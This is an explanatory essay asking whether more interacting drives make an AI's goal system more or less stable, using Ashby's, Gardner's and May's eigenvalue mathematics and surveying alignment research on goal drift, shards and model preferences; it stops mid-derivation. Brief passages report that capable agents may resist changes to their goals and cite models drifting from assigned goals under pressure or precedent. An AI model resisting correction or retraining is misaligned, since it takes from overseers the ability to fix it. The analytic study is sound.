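# Does adding more interacting drives make an AI's goal system more or less stable?

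## Drives, interactions and what "stable" means

When an AI has several goals, they can conflict with or support each other, and it is not obvious whether adding more makes the whole system more or less stable. Ecologists have argued over much the same question about species since the 1950s. Their argument produced mathematics that describes when a large system of interacting parts is stable. This mathematics is not specific to living things, but it is less clear whether an AI meets its assumptions.

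An AI research assistant that looks things up, runs code and writes answers might have three drives. Curiosity pushes it to open one more source, caution pushes it to check a result, ask a question or stop, and helpfulness pushes it to hand over what the user asked for. The strength of each drive changes with experience. A string of surprising results strengthens curiosity, and a mistake that costs a user money strengthens caution. A change in one drive also affects the others, since an assistant that does more checking does less exploring. Suppose a developer adds a fourth drive, thrift, which pushes the assistant to use less computing time. After a run of mistakes, would it return to its old balance of drives more readily than before, or less?

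Each of these is a *drive*: a part of an agent that pushes its behaviour towards one kind of outcome and whose strength can change. The *goal system* is all of an agent's drives together with the way they affect one another and settle on an action. Usage varies. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, reserves "drive" for the influence that determines whether current behaviour continues, stops or changes, and keeps it apart from the agent's reasoning. In the sense that the ecologists' mathematics needs, an agent can have dozens. (Having dozens does not rule out a single objective. As *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out, a fixed formula can collapse many drives into one number.)

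An *equilibrium* is a set of drive strengths that stay constant unless disturbed. *Self-limitation*, written d, is how strongly a disturbed drive returns to its equilibrium strength when the others are held fixed. The *interaction matrix*, which ecologists call the community matrix, shows how a small change in each drive near equilibrium affects how fast every other drive strengthens or weakens. Self-limitation appears on its diagonal as −d. Applying this matrix to an AI is an inference from ecology and assumes that drive strengths can be measured.

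Close to equilibrium, a table of constants describes the interactions between drives well, although real interactions are surely nonlinear and saturate. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that any smooth system tends to the linear form near a resting state. In that form, if x₁, x₂ and so on stand for how far each drive is above or below its usual level, the rate of change of drive i is aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + …, where the a's are the numbers in row i of the matrix.

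We can use the matrix to work out what happens after a small disturbance. Certain patterns of disturbance keep their shape and only grow or shrink, each at a rate given by its *eigenvalue* λ. Over a time t, the pattern's size is multiplied by e^(λt). A rate of −2 leaves about 14% of the disturbance after one unit of time, while a rate of +1 multiplies it by 2.7. If λ is complex, the drives also swing back and forth, and only the real part of λ determines whether the pattern grows or shrinks. Almost every disturbance contains at least a trace of every pattern, so one growing pattern is enough to make the system unstable. According to *Stability of Ecological Systems*, a review by Chen, Wang and Liu (2023), the system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance if all the real parts are negative, and does not if even one is positive. If the largest real part is exactly zero, the linear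 approximation can't determine whether the system is stable.

### Three stable parts, one unstable whole

Ashby wanted to know how a brain built from a vast number of parts could stay in balance at all, and one of his examples bears directly on adding drives. He starts with three separate systems of one variable each:

- dx/dt = −x − 2q − 2r
- dy/dt = −2p − y + r
- dz/dt = p + q − z

The letters p, q and r are inputs from outside. If the inputs stay constant, each system settles down by itself, at a rate of −1. Ashby then joins them by letting each system supply the others' inputs, so that p = x, q = y and r = z. Ashby's variables had no names. With the research assistant's drives as labels, the joined system has this interaction matrix:

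| Effect on | of curiosity | of caution | of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| curiosity | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| caution | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| helpfulness | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The labels describe a plausible agent. Curiosity and caution suppress each other. Helpfulness also suppresses curiosity, because the user's task leaves no time for exploring, and it slightly increases caution. Curiosity and caution each slightly increase helpfulness.

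Subtracting λ from each diagonal entry and setting the determinant to zero gives λ³ + 3λ² − 4 = 0. The coefficient 3 is the negative of the sum of the diagonal entries, which is −3. The λ term drops out because the three two-by-two determinants along the diagonal are −3, 3 and 0, which sum to zero. The constant term is −4 because the determinant of the whole matrix is 4. The equation factors into (λ − 1)(λ + 2)² = 0, so the eigenvalues are +1, −2 and −2. The positive eigenvalue makes the combined system unstable, even though each of its three parts is stable alone.

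The pattern that belongs to +1 is curiosity up, caution down by the same amount, helpfulness unchanged. Suppose something raises curiosity by 0.1 and leaves the other drives alone. Solving the equations gives a curiosity of 0.1 × (⅓e^t + ⅔e^(−2t)) at time t. At first it falls, to about 0.08, and anyone watching would conclude that the agent was recovering. Meanwhile caution has been dropping, and with less caution to hold it down, curiosity turns round. It stands at 0.67 after three units of time and near 5 after five, with caution almost exactly as far below its usual level. Helpfulness wobbles and returns to normal. (The figure of 5 should not be taken literally, since the linear equations hold only near equilibrium. They show that the agent leaves its old balance, and not where it ends up.)

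In this case, the instability comes from a single pair of drives. Curiosity and caution suppress each other with a strength of 2, but each has a self-limitation of only 1. Those two drives alone have eigenvalues of +1 and −3, so a developer who tested the drives in pairs would catch the problem.

Testing variables singly and in pairs can miss instability that appears only in the whole set. Ashby gives another matrix, with rows (−3, −2, 2), (−6, −5, 6) and (−5, 2, −4), in which each variable is stable alone and every pair is stable. The three together are unstable, with a largest eigenvalue of about +0.27.

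Joining systems can also stabilize them. Ashby joins an unstable pair of variables to an unstable single variable and gets a stable whole. He also connects the same pair of systems in two ways. The first gives eigenvalues of −1 and −1, which is stable, and the second gives +0.41 and −2.41, which is unstable. In another example, a stable system of three variables becomes unstable when one of them is held fixed. This suggests that freezing one of an AI's drives could destabilize the others, even though it sounds safe. In examples this small, stability depends on the entries in the table rather than the number of drives.

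To study large systems, Ashby filled tables with random whole numbers between −9 and 9 and tested each for stability. With two variables, the chance of a stable system is one in four, or three in four if each variable limits itself. The chance appeared to shrink as the tables grew. Ashby admitted that his results proved little, but he suggested presuming that a large system is unstable until there is evidence otherwise. Twenty years later, the ecologist Robert May turned this presumption into an exact threshold, now known as May's criterion.

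### The older view, and the trouble with the word

Most ecologists of Ashby's day would have expected the opposite. In 1958, Charles Elton argued that simple communities are more easily upset than complex ones. According to *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems*, one of his reasons was that mathematical models with one predator and one prey fluctuate conspicuously. This implied that models with more species would fluctuate less, which nobody had checked.

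MacArthur (1955) gave a more definite argument in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*. If a species becomes abnormally common, having many predators helps spread the surplus. If it becomes scarce, its predators do less damage when they have other things to eat. So the more routes energy can take through a food web, the less a change in one species should disturb the rest. MacArthur measured this as −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of energy that takes route i. A single chain scores zero. Four equal routes score log 4, about 1.39, and four routes carrying 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the energy score about 0.94.

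MacArthur chose the formula partly because it rises with the number of links, as he thought a measure of stability should, so it could hardly have shown that links are harmful. He also left out any steadiness that each species gets from its own physiology, which is the ecological counterpart of self-limitation. The reasoning about alternative routes is still sensible. An agent with several ways of being helpful probably does cope better when one of them fails.

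MacArthur conceded that the intuition behind the word "stability" was ambiguous, and this ambiguity turned out to cause much of the trouble. In *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, Grimm and Wissel (1997) collected 163 definitions of 70 concepts from the literature and judged the general term "so ambiguous as to be useless". They proposed that people specify the property, the quantity being observed, the disturbance and the timescale. *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* similarly criticizes the theory of the 1970s for treating several related properties as one. Four of these properties matter most for a goal system.

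The eigenvalue test detects *local stability*, which means that a system returns to the same equilibrium after a small disturbance. A locally stable system may not return after a large one. For example, an assistant might recover from a hundred minor errors but become permanently timid after one disaster.

*Persistence* means that every part stays present over time, whether or not the levels settle. Suppose the assistant cycles endlessly between exploratory weeks and careful weeks. It fails the local test because the levels never settle, but it is persistent because neither curiosity nor caution disappears. A goal system might also pass the local test without being persistent, if it always returns promptly to an equilibrium in which caution has a strength of zero.

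*Structural stability* concerns changes to the interactions. Chen and colleagues describe it as the capacity to keep the same general behaviour under small disturbances of the model. If we again consider only curiosity and caution, each with a self-limitation of 1, and they suppress each other with a strength of 0.95, the larger eigenvalue is −0.05 and the pair is locally stable. If the suppression rises to 1.05, the eigenvalue becomes +0.05 and the pair is unstable. A developer who tested only the first version would have passed an agent that a minor update could destabilize. Structural stability probably matters more for software than for ecosystems, since developers retrain and patch an AI far faster than evolution changes a food web.

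Finally, the stability of the whole differs from the stability of each part. If sixteen species fluctuate independently, each by 20% around the same average, their total fluctuates by only 5%. Plant ecologists have found a similar effect in the field. *Reconciling links between diversity and population stability across global plant communities* reports wide agreement that plant diversity makes a community's productivity more stable. Earlier studies found that diversity makes individual populations less stable, though this is still debated. Elton's followers and May's can therefore both be right about different quantities.

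Averaging works in a meadow because one grass can replace another as a producer of hay. We shouldn't expect an AI's many drives to average out into even-tempered behaviour in the same way, because a drive like curiosity can't replace one like caution. An agent's total activity may stay constant only because it explores more whenever it checks less.

Sometimes, though, the overall behaviour matters most, and the parts have to change to preserve it. Shkolnikov tested simulated controllers, each with only twenty adjustable numbers, that steered a body around a virtual dish. Controllers lasted longer near food, and mutated copies of the survivors replaced those that died. When Shkolnikov reversed the left and right food sensors, a controller frozen at its learned settings steered away from the food because it could not adjust to the change. A population that was still free to adapt developed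 a new mapping from sensors to steering and found the food again.

### Three timescales

In an AI, "stable" also covers processes that run at very different speeds. The active drive can change from one second to the next, and the strength of each drive changes through learning. An agent that can examine itself may also decide whether it wants to keep its drives.

The quickest of these, switching between behaviours, is easy to mistake for instability. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) describes simulated animals with two drives: energy, with a set point of 0.7, and socialness, with a set point of 0.8. An animal that falls below a set point becomes hungry or lonely. The model calculates the intensity of each behaviour from the size of the shortfall and how much food or company the animal perceives nearby. The animal then performs the behaviour with the highest intensity, either eating or touching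 a companion, and success raises the level that was low. This selection rule is an *arbiter*, a mechanism that turns several drives into one action. Switching between the two behaviours keeps both levels near their set points, though the animal would look indecisive to someone who logged only its actions.

Over a long task, however, the goal a model pursues can shift and stay shifted, even after training is over. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, then sent them messages urging lower emissions instead. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by how each model's money was invested at each step, so a model that drifted could return to zero. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini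 had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, though both had been steady under direct pressure. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025 and set one assigned goal against one outside pressure, which is much simpler than a system of interacting drives. It does show why Grimm and Wissel want people to name the disturbance, since the same model could be stable against argument but not against precedent.

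Learning can change the strengths of the drives themselves. Herd (2023), in *The alignment stability problem*, argues that researchers think a lot about giving an AI the right goals and much less about whether it will keep them. An AI that keeps learning after release may come to understand its goals differently, which would shift its alignment even though it never decided to change. The analogy with species is closest here. If training strengthens whichever drives led to reward, and one drive's success leaves fewer occasions for another, then drives rise and fall somewhat as competing populations do. This comparison is an inference that Herd does not make.

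Herd expects a single goal to be the easy case for stability under reflection, as opposed to stability under learning. A sufficiently intelligent agent that cares about consequences will try to stop its goals from changing, because a future self with other goals would do less for the present ones. This works well if the agent's values form a coherent whole. With several goals, more can go wrong, and Herd thinks the agent could end up with only one of them after enough reflection and self-modification, though he gives no mechanism for this. Humans are the obvious counterexample. Herd observes that most people who wanted to help others before gaining or losing a religion still want to afterwards. But human lives are short and people cannot edit their own brains, so the example addresses only part of the concern.

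Researchers have long disagreed about whether the mathematics of interacting parts applies to reflection at all. In May 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote on a mailing list that nobody can reliably predict the stability of a complex system from first principles. He concluded that intuitions about goal systems were probably wrong, and that serious study would have to wait for AIs of roughly a chimpanzee's intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the whole framing in *Re: supergoal stability* (2002). He argued that a mind improving itself makes choices, and that a designer who sees only random drift in that process will overlook the forces that make it more than drift.

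Both positions have some merit, and Goertzel's later work suggests how they fit together. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving an AI goals about its own goals: either to keep them, or to let them change only at a modest pace. The agent does choose, as Yudkowsky wanted. But each round of self-modification also turns one version of the agent into the next, and Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem to analyze where this sequence leads. If every round multiplies the distance between any two possible versions by at most c, a fixed number below 1, the sequence converges on the same end point wherever it began. With c at 0.8, ten rounds shrink an initial difference to at most about a tenth of its size.

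This stabilizes self-modification roughly as a negative eigenvalue stabilizes a disturbed drive. Goertzel only sketches his proofs and does not expect absolute guarantees, and the hard part is showing that a real agent's revisions would contract at all. Still, a mind that makes choices passes through a series of states, so it remains meaningful to ask whether it is stable. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against the assumption that the interactions are random, because an agent that deliberately repairs its own conflicts would have an interaction matrix quite unlike one filled with random numbers.

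### Stable and bad

A goal system can be stable in every one of these senses and still be terrible. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips, and so would turn the world into paperclips. It has one drive, so its interaction matrix is a single number, and no other drive can pull it off course. By Herd's reasoning, it would also resist any attempt to change its goal, including any second thoughts of its own.

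Yudkowsky used the example in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. The essay is about the content of human values, though its title could suggest instability. He argues that human values have many dimensions and that omitting a single one can make the future worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another imagined mind cares about the feeling of discovery but not about discovering anything, and spends eternity believing that it has just had a breakthrough.

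The goals in both minds are stable, but the value of the outcome is fragile because it is sensitive to what went into the goal system at the start. The essay mostly states this conclusion and leaves the defence to Yudkowsky's earlier writing. One can doubt that a single omission matters so much, or think that a mixture of drives might soften the effect of a badly chosen target. These disputes are about what the goals lead to, so a goal system's return to equilibrium after a disturbance is not evidence for either side.

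The two ideas meet when interactions among an agent's drives push one of them to zero. The agent then lacks a value, like the minds in Yudkowsky's cases, even if its designers put that value in. Anyone who finds the fragility argument convincing should therefore care more about persistence than about local stability. An assistant whose caution settles at zero would pass the eigenvalue test despite having lost that drive, while one that swings between bold and careful weeks still has it.

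## When an AI has interacting drives rather than one objective

It makes sense to ask whether an agent's drives return to balance only if the agent has several drives and the strength of each depends on the others. The research assistant example assumed this, with caution and curiosity each suppressing the other. Real AIs may not work like this. Many researchers would describe a capable agent as having a single objective, with curiosity and caution as just two of the factors in it.

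### The case for a single objective

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, and an agent that maximises it picks the option with the highest expected number. Such an agent can care about dozens of things. A shopper who buys fewer apples when pears become cheaper is making a trade-off, but this doesn't require separate drives for apples and pears that compete with each other. On this view, an assistant that explores less in order to check more is also making a trade-off under a single objective.

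People who expect capable agents to resemble the shopper usually argue that the alternative is wasteful. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until it has no money left. Training and competition should weed out such preferences. *Coherence theorems* formalise the argument about waste. They show that, under various assumptions, an agent either acts as if it maximises some utility function or wastes resources.

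Stability then follows almost for free, provided that the strengths of the drives climb the utility function too. Let U(x₁, …, xₙ) be the utility the agent gets when its drives have strengths x₁ to xₙ, and suppose each drive strengthens or weakens at a rate equal to the slope of U in its direction:

dxᵢ/dt = ∂U/∂xᵢ

The entries of the interaction matrix are then the second derivatives ∂²U/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which make it the *Hessian* of U. The order of differentiation makes no difference for a smooth function, so the matrix is symmetric, and curiosity affects caution exactly as much as caution affects curiosity. Symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, which rules out oscillation. At a strict maximum, U curves downward in every direction, so every eigenvalue is negative. The exception is a peak as flat as that of −x⁴, which has an eigenvalue of zero. The system still returns to such a peak, but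 slowly. This argument holds for any number of drives, so adding more does not make the system unstable.

Ashby's unstable trio could not have arisen this way, because in that table helpfulness weakens curiosity while curiosity strengthens helpfulness. The two effects would have to be mixed second derivatives of one function, and those cannot have opposite signs. Letting some drives adjust faster than others can make the two effects differ in size, but they would still have the same sign.

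This is a strong argument, but it shows less than it seems to, because adding a term to U can move the maximum. Suppose the assistant's utility is −½(c − 10)², where c is the number of checks per task. The assistant settles at ten checks, with an eigenvalue of −1. Adding a second term for thrift, −½c², moves the maximum from ten checks to five and changes the eigenvalue to −2, so the assistant recovers from disturbances twice as fast.

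New terms can also create several maxima. The earlier pair of drives that suppressed each other with a strength of 1.05 was unstable even though its matrix is symmetric. If x and y are the deviations of curiosity and caution from their usual levels, the pair climbs the function −½(x² + y²) − 1.05xy. Its balance point is a saddle, with higher ground in two opposite directions. Adding −¼(x⁴ + y⁴) keeps the deviations from growing without limit and produces two peaks, one with curiosity about 0.22 above its usual level and caution 0.22 below, and the other with these reversed. Both peaks are stable, with eigenvalues of −0.10 and −2.20, and a tiny push at the start determines which one the agent reaches. An agent of this kind will therefore settle, but perhaps not at the balance its developer tested.

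### Drives with functions of their own

The argument also has a gap, because an agent can have a utility function over outcomes without its drive strengths changing in the direction that increases it. If each drive learns from its own signal, as in agents built with one learner per drive, then each changes to increase its own function. Curiosity might grow with whatever makes caution shrink. Suppose each drive limits itself with strength 1, and the effect between them is +2 in one direction and −2 in the other. The eigenvalues are then −1 ± 2i, so the drives spiral as they settle. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* cites an analysis that splits the dynamics of competing learners into a convergent part and a rotational part. With a single shared objective, only the convergent part remains.

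Having many drives isn't enough to escape the objection. Making their importance depend on the situation isn't enough either, because the formula that collapses them into one number can take the situation as an input. According to the same paper, a drive that acts as a limit does resist being collapsed this way. Suppose an animal must gather food while keeping its average risk of death within 5%. Foraging carries a risk of 10%, and staying at home carries none but yields no food. Foraging every day breaks the limit, so staying at home is better. But foraging on half the days, chosen at random, meets the limit exactly and is better than staying at home. The mixture is therefore better than either plan alone. That can't happen for an agent that maximises the expected value of a single number, because a mixture of two plans always scores between them.

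A common way to enforce such a limit is to increase caution while the average risk is above the budget and reduce it while the risk is below. Foraging then strengthens caution, and caution weakens foraging. These effects have opposite signs, which could not happen if both drives were climbing the same function. This last step is an inference from standard methods of constrained optimisation and is not in the paper.

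### Shards

Advocates of *shard theory* doubt that training produces a single objective. The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the theory to explain human values. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, in its summary *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes a *shard* as an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has formed and certain contexts activate. For example, seeing a friend smile triggers a reward in the brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This creates an influence towards friendship that activates in similar situations later.

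According to the LessWrong forum's entry on *shard theory*, the idea also applies to neural networks, and large networks may contain shards sophisticated enough that it is useful to model them as negotiating with each other. In a 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP, the host contrasted "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires" as pictures of superhuman AI.

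A mix of shards could still be one utility function that takes context as an input. An ecologist's matrix would apply only if shards affected one another's later strength. This seems likely. If a person's friendship shard often wins, they go to parties, which reinforce that shard further, and they have fewer chances to reinforce a shard for a solitary hobby. But shard theory is informal and has no equations for these effects.

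There are some reasons to expect separate drives inside a trained network. *Selection processes for subagents* (2022) describes a hypothetical animal that must react immediately to a predator of unknown strength. The animal saves time by preparing plans to fight and to flee in parallel, then using whichever fits. The essay also suggests that training might find several small circuits, each serving one goal, more easily than one large circuit serving them all. It proposes experiments to test these ideas but reports no results.

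### Committees and contracts

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from the theorems themselves. He describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and won't swap it for the other. Its preferences are *incomplete* because it ranks neither topping above the other but isn't indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would be willing to swap. Nobody can lead this agent through a circle of trades, so it wastes nothing.

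Wentworth explains this with a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and any change needs the consent of both. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, as long as the number of options is finite. The minimum number of members is the "order dimension" of the preference graph, which is two in the pizza example.

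Financial markets are the main real example of a system that is very hard to exploit but generally has no utility function. A market lacks one because its behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on past trades. The strengths of an agent's drives could play the same role as the traders' wealth. Two copies of an assistant might then face identical choices and decide differently because their recent experiences had changed the strengths of their drives in different ways.

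This is a weaker kind of stability than recovery. If somebody pushes the committee from pepperoni to mushroom, it stays with mushroom. This corresponds roughly to an eigenvalue of zero, where a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks.

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he credits Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, with convincing him that such committees have a reason to merge. In the new example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a swap. John gets a utility of 1 from anchovy, 2 from mushroom and 3 from pepperoni. David gets 1 from mushroom, 2 from pepperoni and 3 from anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can get stuck if the swaps on offer go through anchovy, because John vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

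Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto with a certain probability. They set the two probabilities so that anchovy turns up as often as before, and the only net effect is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni pizzas. If that happens a tenth of the time, each gains 0.1 on average. Committees that keep finding such contracts end up with a complete ranking and become a single utility maximiser.

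This is probably the best argument that interacting drives are a passing phase. Wentworth presents it as an intuitive sketch with open problems. The members must agree about which offers are likely to come up, and bargaining must not break down. They also have to ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. Drives inside a neural network can't sign anything, so training or deliberate self-modification would have to replace the contract. Even if that works, the agent has several drives that affect one another until the process ends in a single utility function, and it might lose one of them before then.

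### What language models choose

Most of the evidence about real AIs concerns the preferences of language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers put each pair in both orders. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

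Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, a model should pick the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The fit improved with model capability. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, while coin flips would give 25%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. More capable models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had flipped, as Herd would expect of an agent that protects its goals.

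The result that drew the most attention was that OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison with a neutral answer available, and GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. The ranking it gave when forced to choose may still reflect a slight real preference, but a preference that disappears when the model can decline to choose is unlikely to be a drive.

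Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tried a harder test. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. The models chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, this held at every step in only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So a model might rank version five above version four and still choose version four more often over the unrelated statements.

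A fall from 50% to 48% is enough to fail this test, so the average probably exaggerates the disorder, and a rising curve fitted most sequences well. But the models mostly gave near-unanimous answers to each pair, so chance is unlikely to explain all the reversals. Letting a model reason first helped a good deal, raising the smallest version of GPT-5.4 from 25.3% to 58.2%. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the middle version of GPT-5.4 beat the largest.

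A ranking might also be coherent without motivating the model to do anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of new choices by seven models. They then told the same models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a cause, which the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked cause 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since their output won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt stressed that the task was important and had to be done well. Attaching a harmful cause to success made the work worse, with a win rate of 40.5%. An aversion to harm therefore looks more like a drive than the models' detailed rankings do.

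Models' preferences about the work itself seem stronger. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. The models avoided long lists of tedious work more than long lists of creative work. They favoured questions that allowed a very helpful answer, by 204 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and avoided questions with an unwelcome honest answer, by 310 points. In the fitted model, these contributions add up, as the single-utility picture predicts. A question with both features scores −106, so a model would choose it over a reference question about 35% of the time.

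Wang and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as capability rose. This seems to contradict Ajayi and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. A model can have very few cycles among three tasks and still fail somewhere in a sequence of seven steps.

Results from economic settings are just as mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) broadly supports treating models as agents with stable, measurable preferences, and found that further training could set a model's risk tolerance precisely. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models expressed more concern for others and the environment when asked directly than they showed in strategic games, where they favoured their own payoff.

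This suggests that a capable model has a fairly consistent ranking within one kind of question, but that the ranking doesn't reliably carry over to other kinds of behaviour. Neither finding shows whether drives interact. An agent whose many drives had reached a steady balance would also make consistent choices while the balance lasted, and inconsistent choices could come from noise or the wording of the question. To test whether drives interact, researchers would have to disturb one drive and watch the others over time.

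### The nearest thing to a measured matrix

The closest experiment so far is in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026). *Activation steering* means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it writes, which pushes its behaviour one way without retraining. The researchers defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, refusal and disclosing uncertainty. In three small open models, they steered each behaviour that responded reliably, about 50 per model, at five strengths. A separate language model scored the output on all 67 behaviours. For each steered behaviour, the researchers recorded in a table the slope of every score against steering strength.

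Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect. Where two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In one model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. If the scores measured the strengths of drives, the opposite signs would be evidence that the drives don't all climb a single function, because drives that do must affect each other with the same sign. This requirement applies both to immediate rates of change and to the shift that a constant push causes.

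The table was also far from random. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

But the scores describe what a model wrote under a constant push. They don't show whether any drive became stronger or weaker afterwards, or how quickly it would return to normal by itself. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) has a related limitation. It maps cause and effect among a model's values, but measures the effect of steering one value by how often another value's score changes, regardless of direction or size.

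### Which AIs the question applies to

The ecologists' question therefore applies to some AIs much more than others. It hardly applies to an agent whose drives all act to increase one fixed function, though such an agent may have several stable states. It also applies poorly to a language model with fixed weights that answers unrelated questions, because the model's drives start at the same strengths in every conversation. This is less clear when the model works on a long task, since the drift that Menon and colleagues observed built up within a single run.

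The question applies when the strengths of drives persist and different signals change them. An assistant that keeps learning after release could meet this condition, as could an agent with separate learners for its drives or one that tightens and relaxes its own limits. Nobody is known to have measured an interaction matrix for any AI's drives, so it is unknown whether today's most capable agents meet the condition. Measuring one would require nudging each drive in turn and recording how fast every drive then strengthened or weakened. For an agent with 67 drives, that would mean estimating 4,489 numbers.

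## May's criterion: why random interactions set a limit on size

A developer might be able to tell whether an agent is stable without measuring every entry of its interaction matrix. If the interactions are irregular enough to treat as random, stability depends almost entirely on four figures: the number of drives, the share of pairs that affect each other, the typical strength of an effect, and the strength of self-limitation. This result began with a computer experiment in Ashby's laboratory.

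### Gardner and Ashby's random systems

Ashby's random tables had seemed less likely to be stable as they grew. Mark Gardner, who worked under him at the University of Illinois, wanted to know how much this depended on the number of connections. In *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (1968), he gave every variable a random self-limitation between 0.1 and 1 and drew the effects between variables from the range −1 to 1. He then varied the share of those effects that were not zero, which is called the *connectance* and written C.

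Gardner expected connections to matter because they can form loops. Suppose curiosity, caution and helpfulness are each self-limiting, and that curiosity affects caution and caution affects helpfulness, but no effect runs the other way. Curiosity settles by itself, then caution settles because curiosity has stopped disturbing it, and then helpfulness settles. This happens however strong the effects are. A set of self-limiting variables can only become unstable if a variable's effects return to it through other variables, and each extra link may complete such a loop.

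When every variable affected every other, 75% of the two-variable systems were stable. The share fell to 55% with three variables, 33% with four and 6% with six. Removing links restored stability, gradually in the small systems but almost abruptly in the larger ones. With ten variables, nearly every system was stable below a connectance of about 15% and unstable above it. The ten-variable result came from very few matrices, because Gardner's IBM computer needed more than a minute to check each one. Gardner and Ashby published the finding in *Nature* in 1970, using systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables, and suggested that large systems in general have a critical connectance.

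It was harder to say how the critical value changes as a system grows. A curve that Gardner fitted to his results in 1968 implied that a system of twenty variables could have only 5 of 380 possible links. He thought this was too few, since a bigger table has more places to put a link without closing a loop. He suggested that the critical connectance might level off near 10%, which would allow 38 links.

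Robert May, a physicist by training who had become interested in ecology a few years earlier, answered the question in 1972. According to Dunne, in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, most ecologists of the time doubted that mathematics had much to offer them. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, describes May's paper as something of a polemic against the older view that complexity makes ecosystems stable.

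### Deriving the limit

The model is a system of n drives that has an equilibrium. Every drive has the same self-limitation d, so each diagonal entry of the interaction matrix is −d. Each of the other entries has probability C of being a random number drawn from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the *interaction strength*. Otherwise it is zero. Once these entries are drawn, the matrix stays fixed and determines how the drives affect one another, with no further randomness.

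Self-limitation subtracts d from every diagonal entry, which moves every eigenvalue left by d and changes nothing else. So we can find the eigenvalues of the interaction matrix B, which has zeros on its diagonal, and then shift them left by d.

To see how large those eigenvalues can be, suppose that a disturbance moves the drives by amounts v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. Its effect on drive i, through the interactions, is

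bᵢ₁v₁ + bᵢ₂v₂ + … + bᵢₙvₙ

Positive and negative terms are equally likely, so they mostly cancel. Each entry b has a variance of Cσ², because it is present a fraction C of the time and has a variance of σ² when present. Variances of independent numbers add, so the expected square of the sum for each drive is Cσ²(v₁² + … + vₙ²). Summing over all n drives gives nCσ² times the squared size of the original disturbance. The interactions therefore multiply the size of a typical disturbance by about σ√(nC). Because of the cancellation, this factor grows with the square root of n, rather than in proportion to n as it would if all the effects pushed the same way.

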